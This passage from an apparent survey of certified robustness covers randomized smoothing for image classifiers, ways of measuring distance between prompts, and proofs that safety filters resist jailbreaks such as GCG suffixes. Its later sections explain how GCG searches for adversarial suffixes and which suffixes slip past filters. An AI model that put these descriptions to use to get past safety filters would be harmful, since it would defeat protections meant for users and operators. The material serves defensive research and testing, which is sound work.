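The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Suppose the noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and the original classifier labels 99 percent of the cloud "cat" and the rest "dog". When an attacker moves the image, the cloud moves with it, and more of it may fall where the classifier answers "dog". Cohen and colleagues show that the share labelled "cat" falls fastest when the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's move. For 99 percent of the cloud to lie on the "cat" side, that boundary must be 2.33σ from the centre. Any shorter move keeps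 the centre, and therefore more than half of the cloud, on the "cat" side. With this boundary, a move just beyond 2.33σ changes the majority label, so no one can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

A radius of 1.16 covers changing one value from 0 to 255, which has an L2 size of 1. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, the radius covers only 1.16 / √150,528 = 0.003 per value, or about 0.76 of one grey level. Image files usually store whole levels, so the attacker could instead change about 88,000 of the values by one level each.

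### Estimating the probabilities

No one can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9 percent confidence, and set pB to 1 minus this bound.
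4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise abstain.

If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies are "cat", the lower bound is about 0.990 and the radius for σ = 0.5 is again 1.16. If all 100,000 are "cat", the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. With 100,000 samples, the procedure can't certify a larger radius, even for a classifier that labels every image "cat". Reaching 4σ would take about 220,000 samples, and reaching 5σ about 24 million. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses this procedure, with 10,000 samples, which lowers the maximum radius to 3.2σ.

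Sampling makes certificates slow to compute. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image. At that rate, all 50,000 validation images would have taken 64 days, so they certified a sample of 500. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250 images. With a sample that small, chance can shift an accuracy near 50 percent by about three points, which is more than the two-point improvement over earlier work that the paper reports for unaltered images.

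Each certificate also has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where a guarantee must be absolute, and they note that greater confidence requires more samples. The increase is modest, however. Cutting the chance of error to one in a million lowers the ceiling from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the number of samples restores it.

A difference between the proof and the deployed system may matter more. The certificate applies to the majority vote over all possible noise, while a deployed service takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies and abstains if the result is close. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction and abstained on 12 percent of ordinary ImageNet images. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can make the service abstain by pushing the vote towards an even split.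 For a safety filter, the consequences depend on whether the service blocks or admits an input when the filter abstains.

The noise also lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67 percent of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49 percent at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, which allows much larger radii, clean accuracy fell to 44 percent, and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12 percent.

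A defender can recover some accuracy by cleaning up each noisy copy before classifying it. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes removing most of the added noise with a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise step by step), then passing the result to an ordinary classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that diffusion models misjudge the noise at larger radii, which makes the final classifier less accurate.

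### More values, and other norms

The figure of 0.76 grey levels is an instance of a general result. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) study noise that a defender draws independently for each of an image's d values. They prove that, for a fixed noise level, the largest certifiable radius in an Lp norm with p above 2 shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d for L-infinity. Replacing Gaussian noise with another distribution drawn independently for each value does not improve the rate.

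The reason is that random noise partly cancels when summed, while an attack can avoid cancelling. The sum of d independent noise values is typically about σ√d in size. An attacker who raises every value by ε moves the same sum by εd, which matches the effect of the noise when ε reaches σ/√d. On a CIFAR-10 image, the L2 radius of 1.16 covers a change of 5.4 grey levels in every value, seven times as much as on the ImageNet image. To cover 4 levels on the ImageNet image with pA = 0.99, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of 2.6 times the full brightness range, which would hide most of the picture.

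Cohen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. High-resolution images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels, for example, cuts the noise to a quarter, so an image enlarged from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels can tolerate four times the noise. Since √d also grows fourfold, the L-infinity radius need not shrink. The dimension result is therefore most limiting when the label depends on fine detail that averaging would erase. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proposes smoothing in lower-dimensional spaces and proves that this gives an L2 certificate for the full image.

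A certificate in one norm always implies one in another, but often with a very small radius. An L-infinity certificate of 8/255 implies an L2 radius of only 8/255, so it does not cover a change of 9 levels in a single value. An L2 certificate of 36/255 on a CIFAR-10 image covers a change of 0.65 levels in every value. Neither certificate covers shifting the image sideways by one pixel, which can change many values by far more.

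### Rounding errors

All three proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the printed certified radius can be slightly larger than the true one. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploit this error. They find the direction in which the label changes soonest, move the image almost as far as the printed radius allows, and then try many nearby images until they find one that, because of rounding, has a different label but a measured distance within the radius. Measuring distances with ordinary software, they broke certificates for more than half of the random linear classifiers they tested and for up to 15 percent of images with a small MNIST network. They still succeeded, but less often, when they required the exact distance to lie within the radius.

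Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not always work, because the size of the error depends on the data and the model. In the experiments, the error ranged from about 10^−13 to 1,000, and some attacks succeeded even with the radius reduced by 0.1. Jin and colleagues recommend computing the radius with interval arithmetic that always rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up.

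An attacker gains almost nothing from an error in the thirteenth decimal place, because a change just outside the radius would have worked as well. Larger failures are possible. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network with two tiny weights whose label flips when its input crosses zero. An existing program rounded the network's Lipschitz bound down to 0, which implies that no change of any size can alter the label. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that adding the same numbers in a different order can also change the rounded result, so a proof for one implementation may not hold for another.

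### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table shows leading results for deterministic certificates, which use no sampling. The L2 radii are in the same units as before, so 36/255 is 0.14.

| Images and permitted change | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | 65.1% | 79.2% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 40.4% | 54.8% | Melis and colleagues, for the earlier SortNet |
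| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L2 108/255 | 55.8% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, L2 36/255 | 41.2% | 57.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, L2 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% | Hu and colleagues |

SortNet is a network with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also ranks Lipschitz methods first at 8/255. Ordinary ReLU networks have improved slowly at that radius, from 32 percent in 2018 to 36 percent in 2026.

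Smoothing remains stronger at large L2 radii. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 classifier had a certified accuracy of 37 percent on ImageNet at radius 1, well above the 22.4 percent in the table. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3 percent on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 and 32.7 percent on ImageNet at radius 1.5. It also reports certificates at radius 2 with σ = 0.25. That is about twice the largest radius the standard procedure can certify at that σ with 100,000 samples, so the paper must use a different bound, which makes its figures hard to compare with the others. Methods that remove noise with diffusion models still have the best results on ImageNet, according to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), whose own method is 9 to 12 times faster.

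Classifiers score much higher when researchers test them with attacks than when they require proofs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a best attack-tested accuracy of 75.3 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 35 points above the best certified figure. The two figures come from different networks. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) notes that, for any one network, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack and attack-tested accuracy is an upper bound.

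The results of Melis and colleagues help explain the gap. At 8/255, their seven-layer network reached 42.0 percent under AutoAttack when they trained it only to resist attacks. When they trained it for certification, it reached 36.7 percent under the same attacks, and their verifier proved 35.8 percent. Loose proofs therefore account for about one point of the gap, and training for certification accounts for about five. The other 33 points are the difference between the small network trained only to resist attacks and the far larger network that holds the record under attack testing. The verifier is accurate on networks designed for it, but no one has yet trained a network that is both certifiable at this radius and as capable as the best attack-tested ones.

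Certified networks also lose accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel puts the best ordinary classifier at 99.5 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for SortNet. Bunzel's figure for the best ordinary classifier on ImageNet is 91.0 percent, compared with 57.0 percent for the better of the two ImageNet networks in the table. Attack-tested networks lose less accuracy, and the 75.3 percent record holder labels 93.6 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

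On ImageNet, the best accuracy measured under attack is 62.1 percent, where the attack can change every value by up to 4 grey levels. The deterministic certificate that covers 41.2 percent of images has an L2 radius of 36/255. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, that radius allows a change of 0.09 of a grey level in each.

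## Choosing the set for text: ways to measure distance between prompts

A small change to a picture moves each pixel value a little. A prompt consists of tokens, and there is nothing halfway between one token and the next. An attacker can only replace a token, add one or remove one. Adding the single word "not" reverses a sentence, while a complete rewording can leave its meaning intact. Before proving anything about text, researchers therefore have to choose a way to measure distance. They have mainly used four:

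- Synonym lists: each word may change only to a word on a fixed list.
- Tokens changed: the number of positions at which two texts of equal length have different tokens, also called Hamming distance.
- Edit distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, also called Levenshtein distance.
- Embedding distance: the distance between embeddings, which are the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model assigns to tokens or whole sentences.

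The table compares five texts with "The film was good". Each word counts as one token, and "movie" is assumed to be on the list for "film" and "great" on the list for "good".

| New text | Same opinion? | Synonym lists | Tokens changed | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The movie was great | Yes | Inside | 2 | 2 |
| The film was bad | No | Outside | 1 | 1 |
| The film was not good | No | Outside | Undefined | 1 |
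| Honestly the film was good | Yes | Outside | Undefined | 1 |
| I enjoyed watching it | Yes | Outside | 4 | 4 |

None of these measures separates the texts that keep the opinion from those that reverse it. An edit-distance ball large enough to include "The movie was great" also includes both reversals. The table omits embedding distances because they depend on the model that supplies the vectors.

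The sets also differ enormously in size. If each of ten words has five synonyms, each position has six options, and the set contains 6^10, or about 60 million, sentences, few enough to run a fast classifier on all of them. If an attacker can instead append any 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 possible suffixes, too many for any computer to check.

### Synonym lists

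*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) presented some of the first certificates for text. The main task was to label film reviews from IMDB as positive or negative. Each word had up to eight substitutes, which were its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "good" and "bad", often have similar vectors, so the researchers used vectors that others had adjusted to keep opposites apart. A language model then ruled out substitutes that made the text much less probable. The median review had 10^31 permitted variants.

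To certify a review, Jia and colleagues used interval bounds, which need a range for each input number. They drew the smallest box around the vectors of a word and its substitutes. Suppose "good" has the vector (2, 1), "great" (3, 2) and "fine" (1, 2). The box then runs from 1 to 3 in the first number and from 1 to 2 in the second. It also contains points such as (3, 1) that belong to no word, which makes the bounds looser. They tightened the bounds by letting the network adjust its word vectors during training.

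A search program attacked each network by repeatedly combining and altering promising word substitutions. A normally trained network kept 8 percent accuracy under this attack. For example, it changed its label for one negative review when "found" became "discovered". Adding four randomly altered copies of each review to the training data raised accuracy under attack to 35 percent. Training for tight interval bounds raised it to 75 percent, and the bounds proved that no allowed substitutions could push it below 74.2 percent. However, this training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89 to 81 percent. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours.

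The lists have to stay short because chains of similar words can connect words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues grouped all words connected by such chains, one group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore allowed only one substitution per word, always from the original word's list. Unlike with norm balls, the original review may then lie outside the set around the altered review that a service receives, because a word can be on another word's list of nearest neighbours without the reverse being true.

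Short lists mostly preserve the correct label, but an attacker can ignore them and misspell a word, add one or rewrite the sentence, so this set fails the first of the four questions. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that inserting a single word invalidates any certificate that covers only substitutions.

Researchers chose synonym lists partly because interval bounds can handle few other kinds of change. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain that if any word may replace any other, the box at each position must contain the whole vocabulary, so the set includes every sentence of that length. Insertions and deletions change the number of inputs, which interval bounds assume is fixed. Interval bounds also work poorly on larger models, even with short synonym lists. *Certified Robustness Against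 Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) certified 76.45 percent of IMDB reviews with a different method, but found interval bounds too loose to use on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018.

### Random deletion and edit distance

Randomized smoothing can cover insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes noisy copies by deleting each token independently with probability p, then takes a majority vote as before.

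Suppose an attacker substitutes r tokens, and imagine applying the same random deletions to the original and the altered text. With probability p^r, the deletions remove all r changed positions, and the two remainders are identical. The original label's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r. If its share was μ and there are two possible labels, it keeps its majority as long as

μ − (1 − p^r) > 1/2.

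Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.99, six edits leave a vote share of at least 0.52, while seven could reduce it to 0.47, so the certified radius is 6. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of no more than 6 at this deletion rate. Raising p to 0.995 increases the maximum radius to 138, but the classifier then receives only one token in 200.

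A large program file can lose that much and remain recognisable. Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware, treating each byte as a token. At p = 0.995, accuracy on unaltered files was 96.5 percent, compared with 98.9 percent for an ordinary classifier. Certified accuracy was 91 percent at a radius of 128 bytes. A ball of that radius around a 10-kilobyte file contains more than 10^606 files.

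Edit distance is also somewhat related to the attacker's effort here, because many attacks change a program piece by piece while keeping it working. But that effort has no fixed limit. When the researchers ran six published attacks without restricting the number of edits, four produced files well outside the certified distance. Smoothing still lowered the success rate of some attacks, but the certificate does not account for this.

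Prose is shorter, and a single word can matter more. *CERT-ED* extends the method to text with more than two possible labels and treats each word as a token. With a deletion rate of p = 0.9, the median certified radius was 6 words for emails in a spam test, the most this rate allows, and 2 words for IMDB reviews. Huang and colleagues note that one adjective can decide whether a review is positive, whereas evidence of fake news is usually spread through an article.

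A radius of 2 around a typical IMDB review covers at least 10^14 texts. The synonym set for a median review is about 10^17 times larger, yet it excludes the same review with one adverb added. We therefore can't infer much about which attacks a set covers from the number of texts in it.

Very short texts are harder still. At a deletion rate of p = 0.9, a four-word sentence loses all its words about two times in three. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with text length, which raised the mean certified radius by more than 50 percent on average. Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid sampling by bounding how much each character edit can change a network's scores. On news articles sorted by topic, their method certified 38.8 percent against one character edit and 13.9 percent against two.

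With edit distance, the required behaviour can change within the set even at a radius of 1, so the answer to the second question, whether it stays the same, is no. *RS-Del* gives the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat". If a sentiment classifier has a certified radius of 1 at the first sentence, it must give the second the same label. At larger radii the set contains more such reversals, but it still excludes an attacker's rewrite of the whole text. *AdaptDel* therefore calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

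Counting changed tokens has both weaknesses and also excludes insertions. If we pad "The film was good" with a blank at the end to allow for an extra word, adding "Honestly" at the front changes all five positions. An attacker can therefore get outside a set that allows only a few changed tokens by adding one harmless word.

These methods suited classification because each text has one correct label, which the test data supply. A proof only has to show that the label stays the same throughout the set, and a vote among a few labels usually has a winner. Malware is especially convenient because an edited program that still does damage should keep the label "malicious", and blocking a program that the edits have broken does little harm. A chatbot can give many acceptable answers in different words, so requiring an identical answer would be too strict, and a vote among whole paragraphs may produce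 no majority. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could be useful for tasks such as translation, where the output is a sentence.

### Distance between embeddings

If we represent prompts as vectors, we can measure the distance between them as we do for images, and so use a norm ball again. But an attacker types text, and most points in the ball do not correspond to any text.

Take the earlier vectors for "good" and "great", (2, 1) and (3, 2), and suppose "bad" is (2, 0). A ball of radius 0.5 around "good" contains no other word, so a certificate for it covers no substitutions. A ball of radius 1.5 contains "great", at distance 1.41, but also "bad", at distance 1. The small ball fails the third question, whether a certificate exists at a useful size, and the large one fails the second.

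Published certificates have the same problem. *CERT-ED* examined TextCRS, which certifies robustness to changes in word vectors and word order. It found that for texts longer than two words, TextCRS's certificates imply an edit-distance radius of zero, meaning they do not cover every possible change of a single word.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study embeddings of whole sentences. They find that networks are easier to verify on smaller balls, but that smaller balls contain fewer unseen sentences. As an alternative, they generate rewordings of a sentence, embed them and draw a box around the resulting vectors, rotating it to fit closely. Networks were easier to verify on these boxes than on balls, and the boxes also contained more unseen rewordings.

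Their main example is a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human, as in "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" When they asked a language model to reword this question, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If the new question's vector falls inside the box, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it. An attacker instead looks for a wording that keeps the original meaning but has a vector outside the box.

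### Sets defined by meaning

The ideal set would contain every text with the same meaning as the original prompt and no others. Tramèr and colleagues' result for images also applies to text, so a distance that always sorted texts correctly would already be a perfect classifier. Recent attempts to measure distance use imperfect models instead.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of safety filters, uses a language model to paraphrase a text while preserving its meaning and tone. The study defines a filter as perfectly robust if it gives the original and all its paraphrases the same score. This tests a useful property, but only on the paraphrases that the language model produces.

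*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tests the distance measure itself. For each text, a person or program supplies two finite lists, one of edits that preserve the meaning and one of edits that change it. The method then computes

gap = (smallest squared distance for a meaning-changing edit) − (largest squared distance for a meaning-preserving edit).

If replacing "film" with "movie" moves the embedding by a squared distance of 0.10 and adding "not" moves it by 0.06, the gap is −0.04, and the embedding model fails the method's test on this sentence. A positive gap proves that the model separates the two lists, but this result doesn't extend to edits outside them, and the lists themselves may be wrong.

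Other methods use meaning to make the classifier steadier but still certify a number of changed words. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaces random words with synonyms, discards altered copies whose embeddings differ too much from the rest, and takes a vote among the others. The average certified radius was 3.51 words for news articles and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. The second figure is worrying because replacing one number in a mathematics problem usually changes the correct answer. The radii are also not strictly proven, because the formula contains a factor defined by the worst permitted change, which *CluCERT* estimates from the unaltered text under an independence assumption. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also certifies a number of changed tokens, although it calls its method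 "Certified Semantic Smoothing".

Using a stronger language model to judge meaning would reduce ordinary mistakes, but attackers can search for the ones that remain. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, used a program that combined token changes with paraphrases to attack models that grade other models' answers. It succeeded in up to 73.8 percent of attempts against one small open model, and in 19.3 percent when a committee of seven models voted. These models judged the quality of answers, but an attacker could run the same kind of search against a model that judges whether two texts mean the same thing.

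## Certifying a safety filter against jailbreaks

A safety filter is easier to certify than a chatbot because it returns one of only two labels. An attacker who wants bomb-making instructions benefits only if the filter mistakenly labels the request harmless. Few people want their own harmless questions blocked, although the altered images described earlier show that someone may want to block other people's. Researchers have therefore aimed for a one-sided guarantee that if the filter flags a harmful request, it also flags every altered version in a stated set.

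Much of this work responds to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG searches for a suffix that makes a model comply with a harmful request. It starts with filler tokens, uses the model's weights to estimate which replacements would help, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The suffixes usually look like gibberish. Suffixes of 20 tokens worked on up to 84 percent of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, even though the researchers did not have its weights. Zou's group also published AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that most of the tests below use.

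### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which adds a guarantee to any existing filter. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a chosen number d of erased tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, erase-and-check flags the prompt.

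To prove the guarantee, suppose the filter flags a request on its own, and an attacker appends a suffix of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then the original request, so the filter flags it. This holds whatever the suffix contains and however the attacker found it. The guarantee therefore covers all 10^100 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, with no need to test any of them.

The share of harmful requests that the filter catches without an attack is therefore a lower bound on the share it catches under any attack in the set. When Kumar and colleagues prompted Llama 2, an open chat model, to act as a filter, it caught 92 percent of the 520 AdvBench requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier that they trained on other AdvBench requests, caught all 120 of its test requests. These percentages hold for every d, but a larger d takes more computing time and causes more false alarms.

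The same argument covers tokens added elsewhere in the prompt, provided the method erases every combination of tokens the attacker might have added. The table gives the number of versions to check for a received prompt of 50 tokens. The last column gives the chance of a false alarm on a harmless prompt if each check independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error.

| What the attacker may add | Versions to check | Chance of a false alarm |
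|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | 2% |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 811 | 56% |
| Up to 3 tokens, each anywhere | 20,876 | Almost 100% |
| Up to 20 tokens, each anywhere | About 10^14 | Almost 100% |

False alarms rise because one mistaken flag on any version is enough to reject the prompt. The measured rates were much lower than independent mistakes would produce, since shortened versions of one prompt resemble each other. For suffixes of up to 30 tokens, both filters passed at least 97 percent of harmless prompts. Llama 2 did worse when the adversarial block could be anywhere in the prompt, and the researchers stopped at blocks of 12 tokens. DistilBERT, which they had trained on shortened harmless prompts, still passed 119 of 120 harmless prompts when the method erased up to 6 tokens from anywhere. That test took 28 seconds per prompt. ChatGPT wrote the harmless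 prompts, so they may be easier to classify than what real users type.

Some false alarms follow from the guarantee itself. "How do I build a bomb calorimeter?" is a chemistry question about an instrument that measures heat, but it is also "How do I build a bomb" followed by a short suffix. Any filter that flags the bomb request with every suffix of up to 20 tokens must flag the chemistry question too.

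The set also contains only prompts in which the harmful request appears word for word. A prompt that misspells "bomb" or rephrases the request is outside it, and Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work. The guarantee does not cover the 8 percent of harmful requests that Llama 2 missed even without an attack.

Versions of the method that use less computation lose the guarantee. One checks only a random sample of the shortened prompts. GCG suffixes of 20 tokens got every harmful request past DistilBERT alone, but checking 30 percent of the shortened prompts caught more than 90 percent of the requests. The researchers built those suffixes to fool only DistilBERT, so an attack designed to fool the whole procedure might do better.

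### SmoothLLM and its assumption

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues published in 2023, protects the chatbot's answers instead of a filter's label. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and sends every copy to the model. A classifier judges whether each answer is a jailbreak, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers that match the majority verdict.

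Suffixes found by computer search are thought to be brittle, so a few wrong characters may disable them. Robey and colleagues turned this idea into the assumption that an attack always fails once at least k characters of its suffix have changed. The probability of a successful defence can then be calculated by counting cases.

If a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters at random, an average of 10 changes fall in the suffix. If k is 6, the attack fails on any copy with at least 6 changes in the suffix, and each copy has a 0.978 probability of having that many. With ten copies, the attacker needs at least six successes to win the vote, and the chance of this is at most about one in 45 million.

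Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two small open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. They used GCG and also PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes and revises the jailbreak. Success faded gradually as they changed more characters, with no sudden drop to zero. For GCG against Llama 2, one of their fitted curves is

success rate after k changes = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

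This gives 21 percent after one change and 4.4 percent after six, and it never falls below 1.3 percent.

They therefore replaced "always fails" with "succeeds with probability at most ε" once k characters have changed. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, the attack fails on a given copy with probability at least 0.978 × 0.95 = 0.929. This raises the upper bound on the attacker's chance of winning a vote of ten copies about 900-fold, to about one in 48,000. Setting ε to zero recovers the original certificate.

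The new assumption is more believable, but it still describes known attacks. Another fitted curve levels off at 4.3 percent and falls below 5 percent only after 28 changes, more than the 24 that SmoothLLM makes in the example. PAIR also requires a higher k than GCG for the same ε. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker does not adapt the suffix to the altered copies. An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM could search for suffixes that survive random changes, and then neither the old k nor the measured ε would apply. Disturbance sets learned from data have the same weakness.

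The curves also average over many suffixes, while the vote calculation requires ε to hold for the particular suffix in the prompt. Suppose 5 percent of suffixes survive every change and the rest always fail. The average success rate is still 5 percent, but extra copies don't help against a suffix that survives in all of them, so 5 percent of attacks would succeed rather than one in 48,000.

### The knapsack bound

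In *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) object that SmoothLLM's assumption already implies the robustness it is supposed to prove. They derive a bound that needs no assumption about attacks. It applies to a smoothed filter, which labels many randomly altered copies of a prompt and blocks the prompt if the share of flagged copies exceeds a threshold.

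Suppose the filter flags a share pA of the altered copies of a harmful request, and an attacker replaces d tokens in the request. The replacement makes some altered copies more likely and others less likely. In the worst case, the filter flags copies that are common for the original request and rare for the attacked one. The bound is the share of the attacked request's copies that the filter would flag in that case.

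Finding it is a version of the knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about choosing items to pack. Each possible copy is an item. Its weight is the probability of getting that copy from the original prompt, and its value is the probability of getting it from the attacked prompt. The worst possible filter flags copies with a total weight of pA and the smallest possible total value. To find them:

1. Divide each copy's value by its weight.
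2. Take copies in order, starting with the lowest ratio, until their weight adds up to pA. Take only part of the last copy if necessary.
3. Add up the values. No filter that flags a share pA of the original's copies can give the attacked prompt a lower score.

The result is simple when the random alteration is masking, which replaces each token with a blank with probability β. Copies of the original that show any of the d replaced tokens cannot come from the attacked prompt, so their value is zero and the worst filter uses them up first. Their total weight is 1 − β^d. As with random deletion in *RS-Del*, this leaves a score of at least

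pA − (1 − β^d).

With β = 0.1 and two replaced tokens, β^d is 0.01. A filter that flags 99.9 percent of the original prompt's copies is guaranteed to flag only 0.9 percent of the attacked prompt's copies. If it flags 90 percent of the original's copies, it has no guarantee against even one replaced token. An image classifier with Gaussian noise can certify a useful radius with a much smaller majority, because the noise is far larger than the attacker's change and the distributions of noisy copies of the original and attacked images overlap heavily.

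A majority vote would certify nothing here, so Chen and colleagues set a threshold of 0.0046 percent. They tested the filter on 100,000 altered copies of harmless prompts. If it flags none of them, the true false-alarm rate per copy is below 0.0046 percent with 99 percent confidence. With 10 percent masking, this threshold allows a certificate for up to four replaced tokens, because 0.1^4 (0.01 percent) is above the threshold and 0.1^5 (0.001 percent) is below it.

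### How large the certificates are

Chen and colleagues certified AdvBench requests against an average of 2.02 changed tokens, using a filter built on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. This version of the filter replaces tokens with random ones instead of blanks. The average against suffixes was 6.41 tokens. Chen and colleagues also attribute the suffix result to GPT-4o in their abstract, but their results table lists it under Llama-3-8B, a much smaller open model. The stated threshold for the suffix test, 0.046 percent, is also doubtful. At that threshold, masking a quarter of the tokens could certify at most 5 suffix tokens, but the reported average for masking is 6.57. A threshold of 0.0046 percent would fit that average.

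They also applied SmoothLLM's random character changes to the GPT-4o filter. Without any assumption about brittle suffixes, the average certificate covered 3.84 changed characters.

For short requests, an average certified radius of two tokens is close to the most that anyone should want. Changing one token turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake", so a correct filter has a certified radius of zero at that request. Chen and colleagues counted how many tokens an attacker could change in each AdvBench request before the meaning had to change, and the average limit was 2.12. Certificates fall further below the limit for longer prompts. Repeating each request five times raised the limit to 14.6 tokens, but the best certificate for a Llama-3-8B filter reached only 6.84.

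Suffix certificates are also limited by how short a legitimate label change can be. Adding "do not answer this question" to a request for bomb instructions can make it harmless, and the phrase is only a few tokens long. A filter certified against longer suffixes must ignore the phrase and still label the request harmful. Erase-and-check does this with d = 20, and Chen and colleagues warn against tuning a smoothed filter so far that it does the same. This error seems minor, since a user who asks for no answer loses little when the service blocks the request, whereas a student with a question about calorimeters loses more.

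The low threshold also means the filter must run many times. For four replaced tokens with 10 percent masking, even the best possible certificate guarantees only that the filter will flag at least one in 10,000 copies. A service that checked 20 copies could miss such an attack 99.8 percent of the time. It would need tens of thousands of filter runs per prompt, compared with 21 for erase-and-check against suffixes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits practical use.

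### Testing the same defences with attacks

Chen and colleagues also measured an upper limit on robustness with white-box tests, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and every part of the defence.

Chen and colleagues found that earlier tests had often failed because the model never read the token sequence that the attack had optimised. GCG chooses a sequence of tokens, but the model receives text and splits it into tokens again, and something as small as an extra space can change the result. They made sure that the tokens matched and ran the corrected attack on 50 AdvBench requests, with suffixes of 20 tokens.

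Four of the defences were fixed, with no randomness: a filter for improbable text, a reminder to behave responsibly, examples of refusals placed in the prompt, and protective text found by computer search. The researchers tried each on three small open models. Robustness was 0 percent in eleven of the twelve combinations and 2 percent in the other. When the attacker knew the model but not the defence, the same reminder stopped between 90 and 100 percent of attacks on Llama-3-8B. Chen and colleagues still consider fixed defences the most practical ones, because real attackers rarely know both.

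Randomised defences stopped far more of the same attacks, between 62 and 88 percent, but the random changes disrupted the search for a suffix, so its failure does not show that no suffix exists. For the smoothed filter, Chen and colleagues point out that "do not answer this question" fits easily into 20 tokens and changes the label by itself. The true robustness of one of the filters, measured at 82 percent, could therefore be zero.

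That suffix defeats the filter but doesn't help the attacker much, because the chatbot then receives a request that includes an instruction not to answer. To do harm, a suffix has to get past the filter without stopping the chatbot from complying. Worst-case tests of the filter alone count any suffix that gets past it as a failure, whether or not the chatbot would comply.

### Certificates published in 2026

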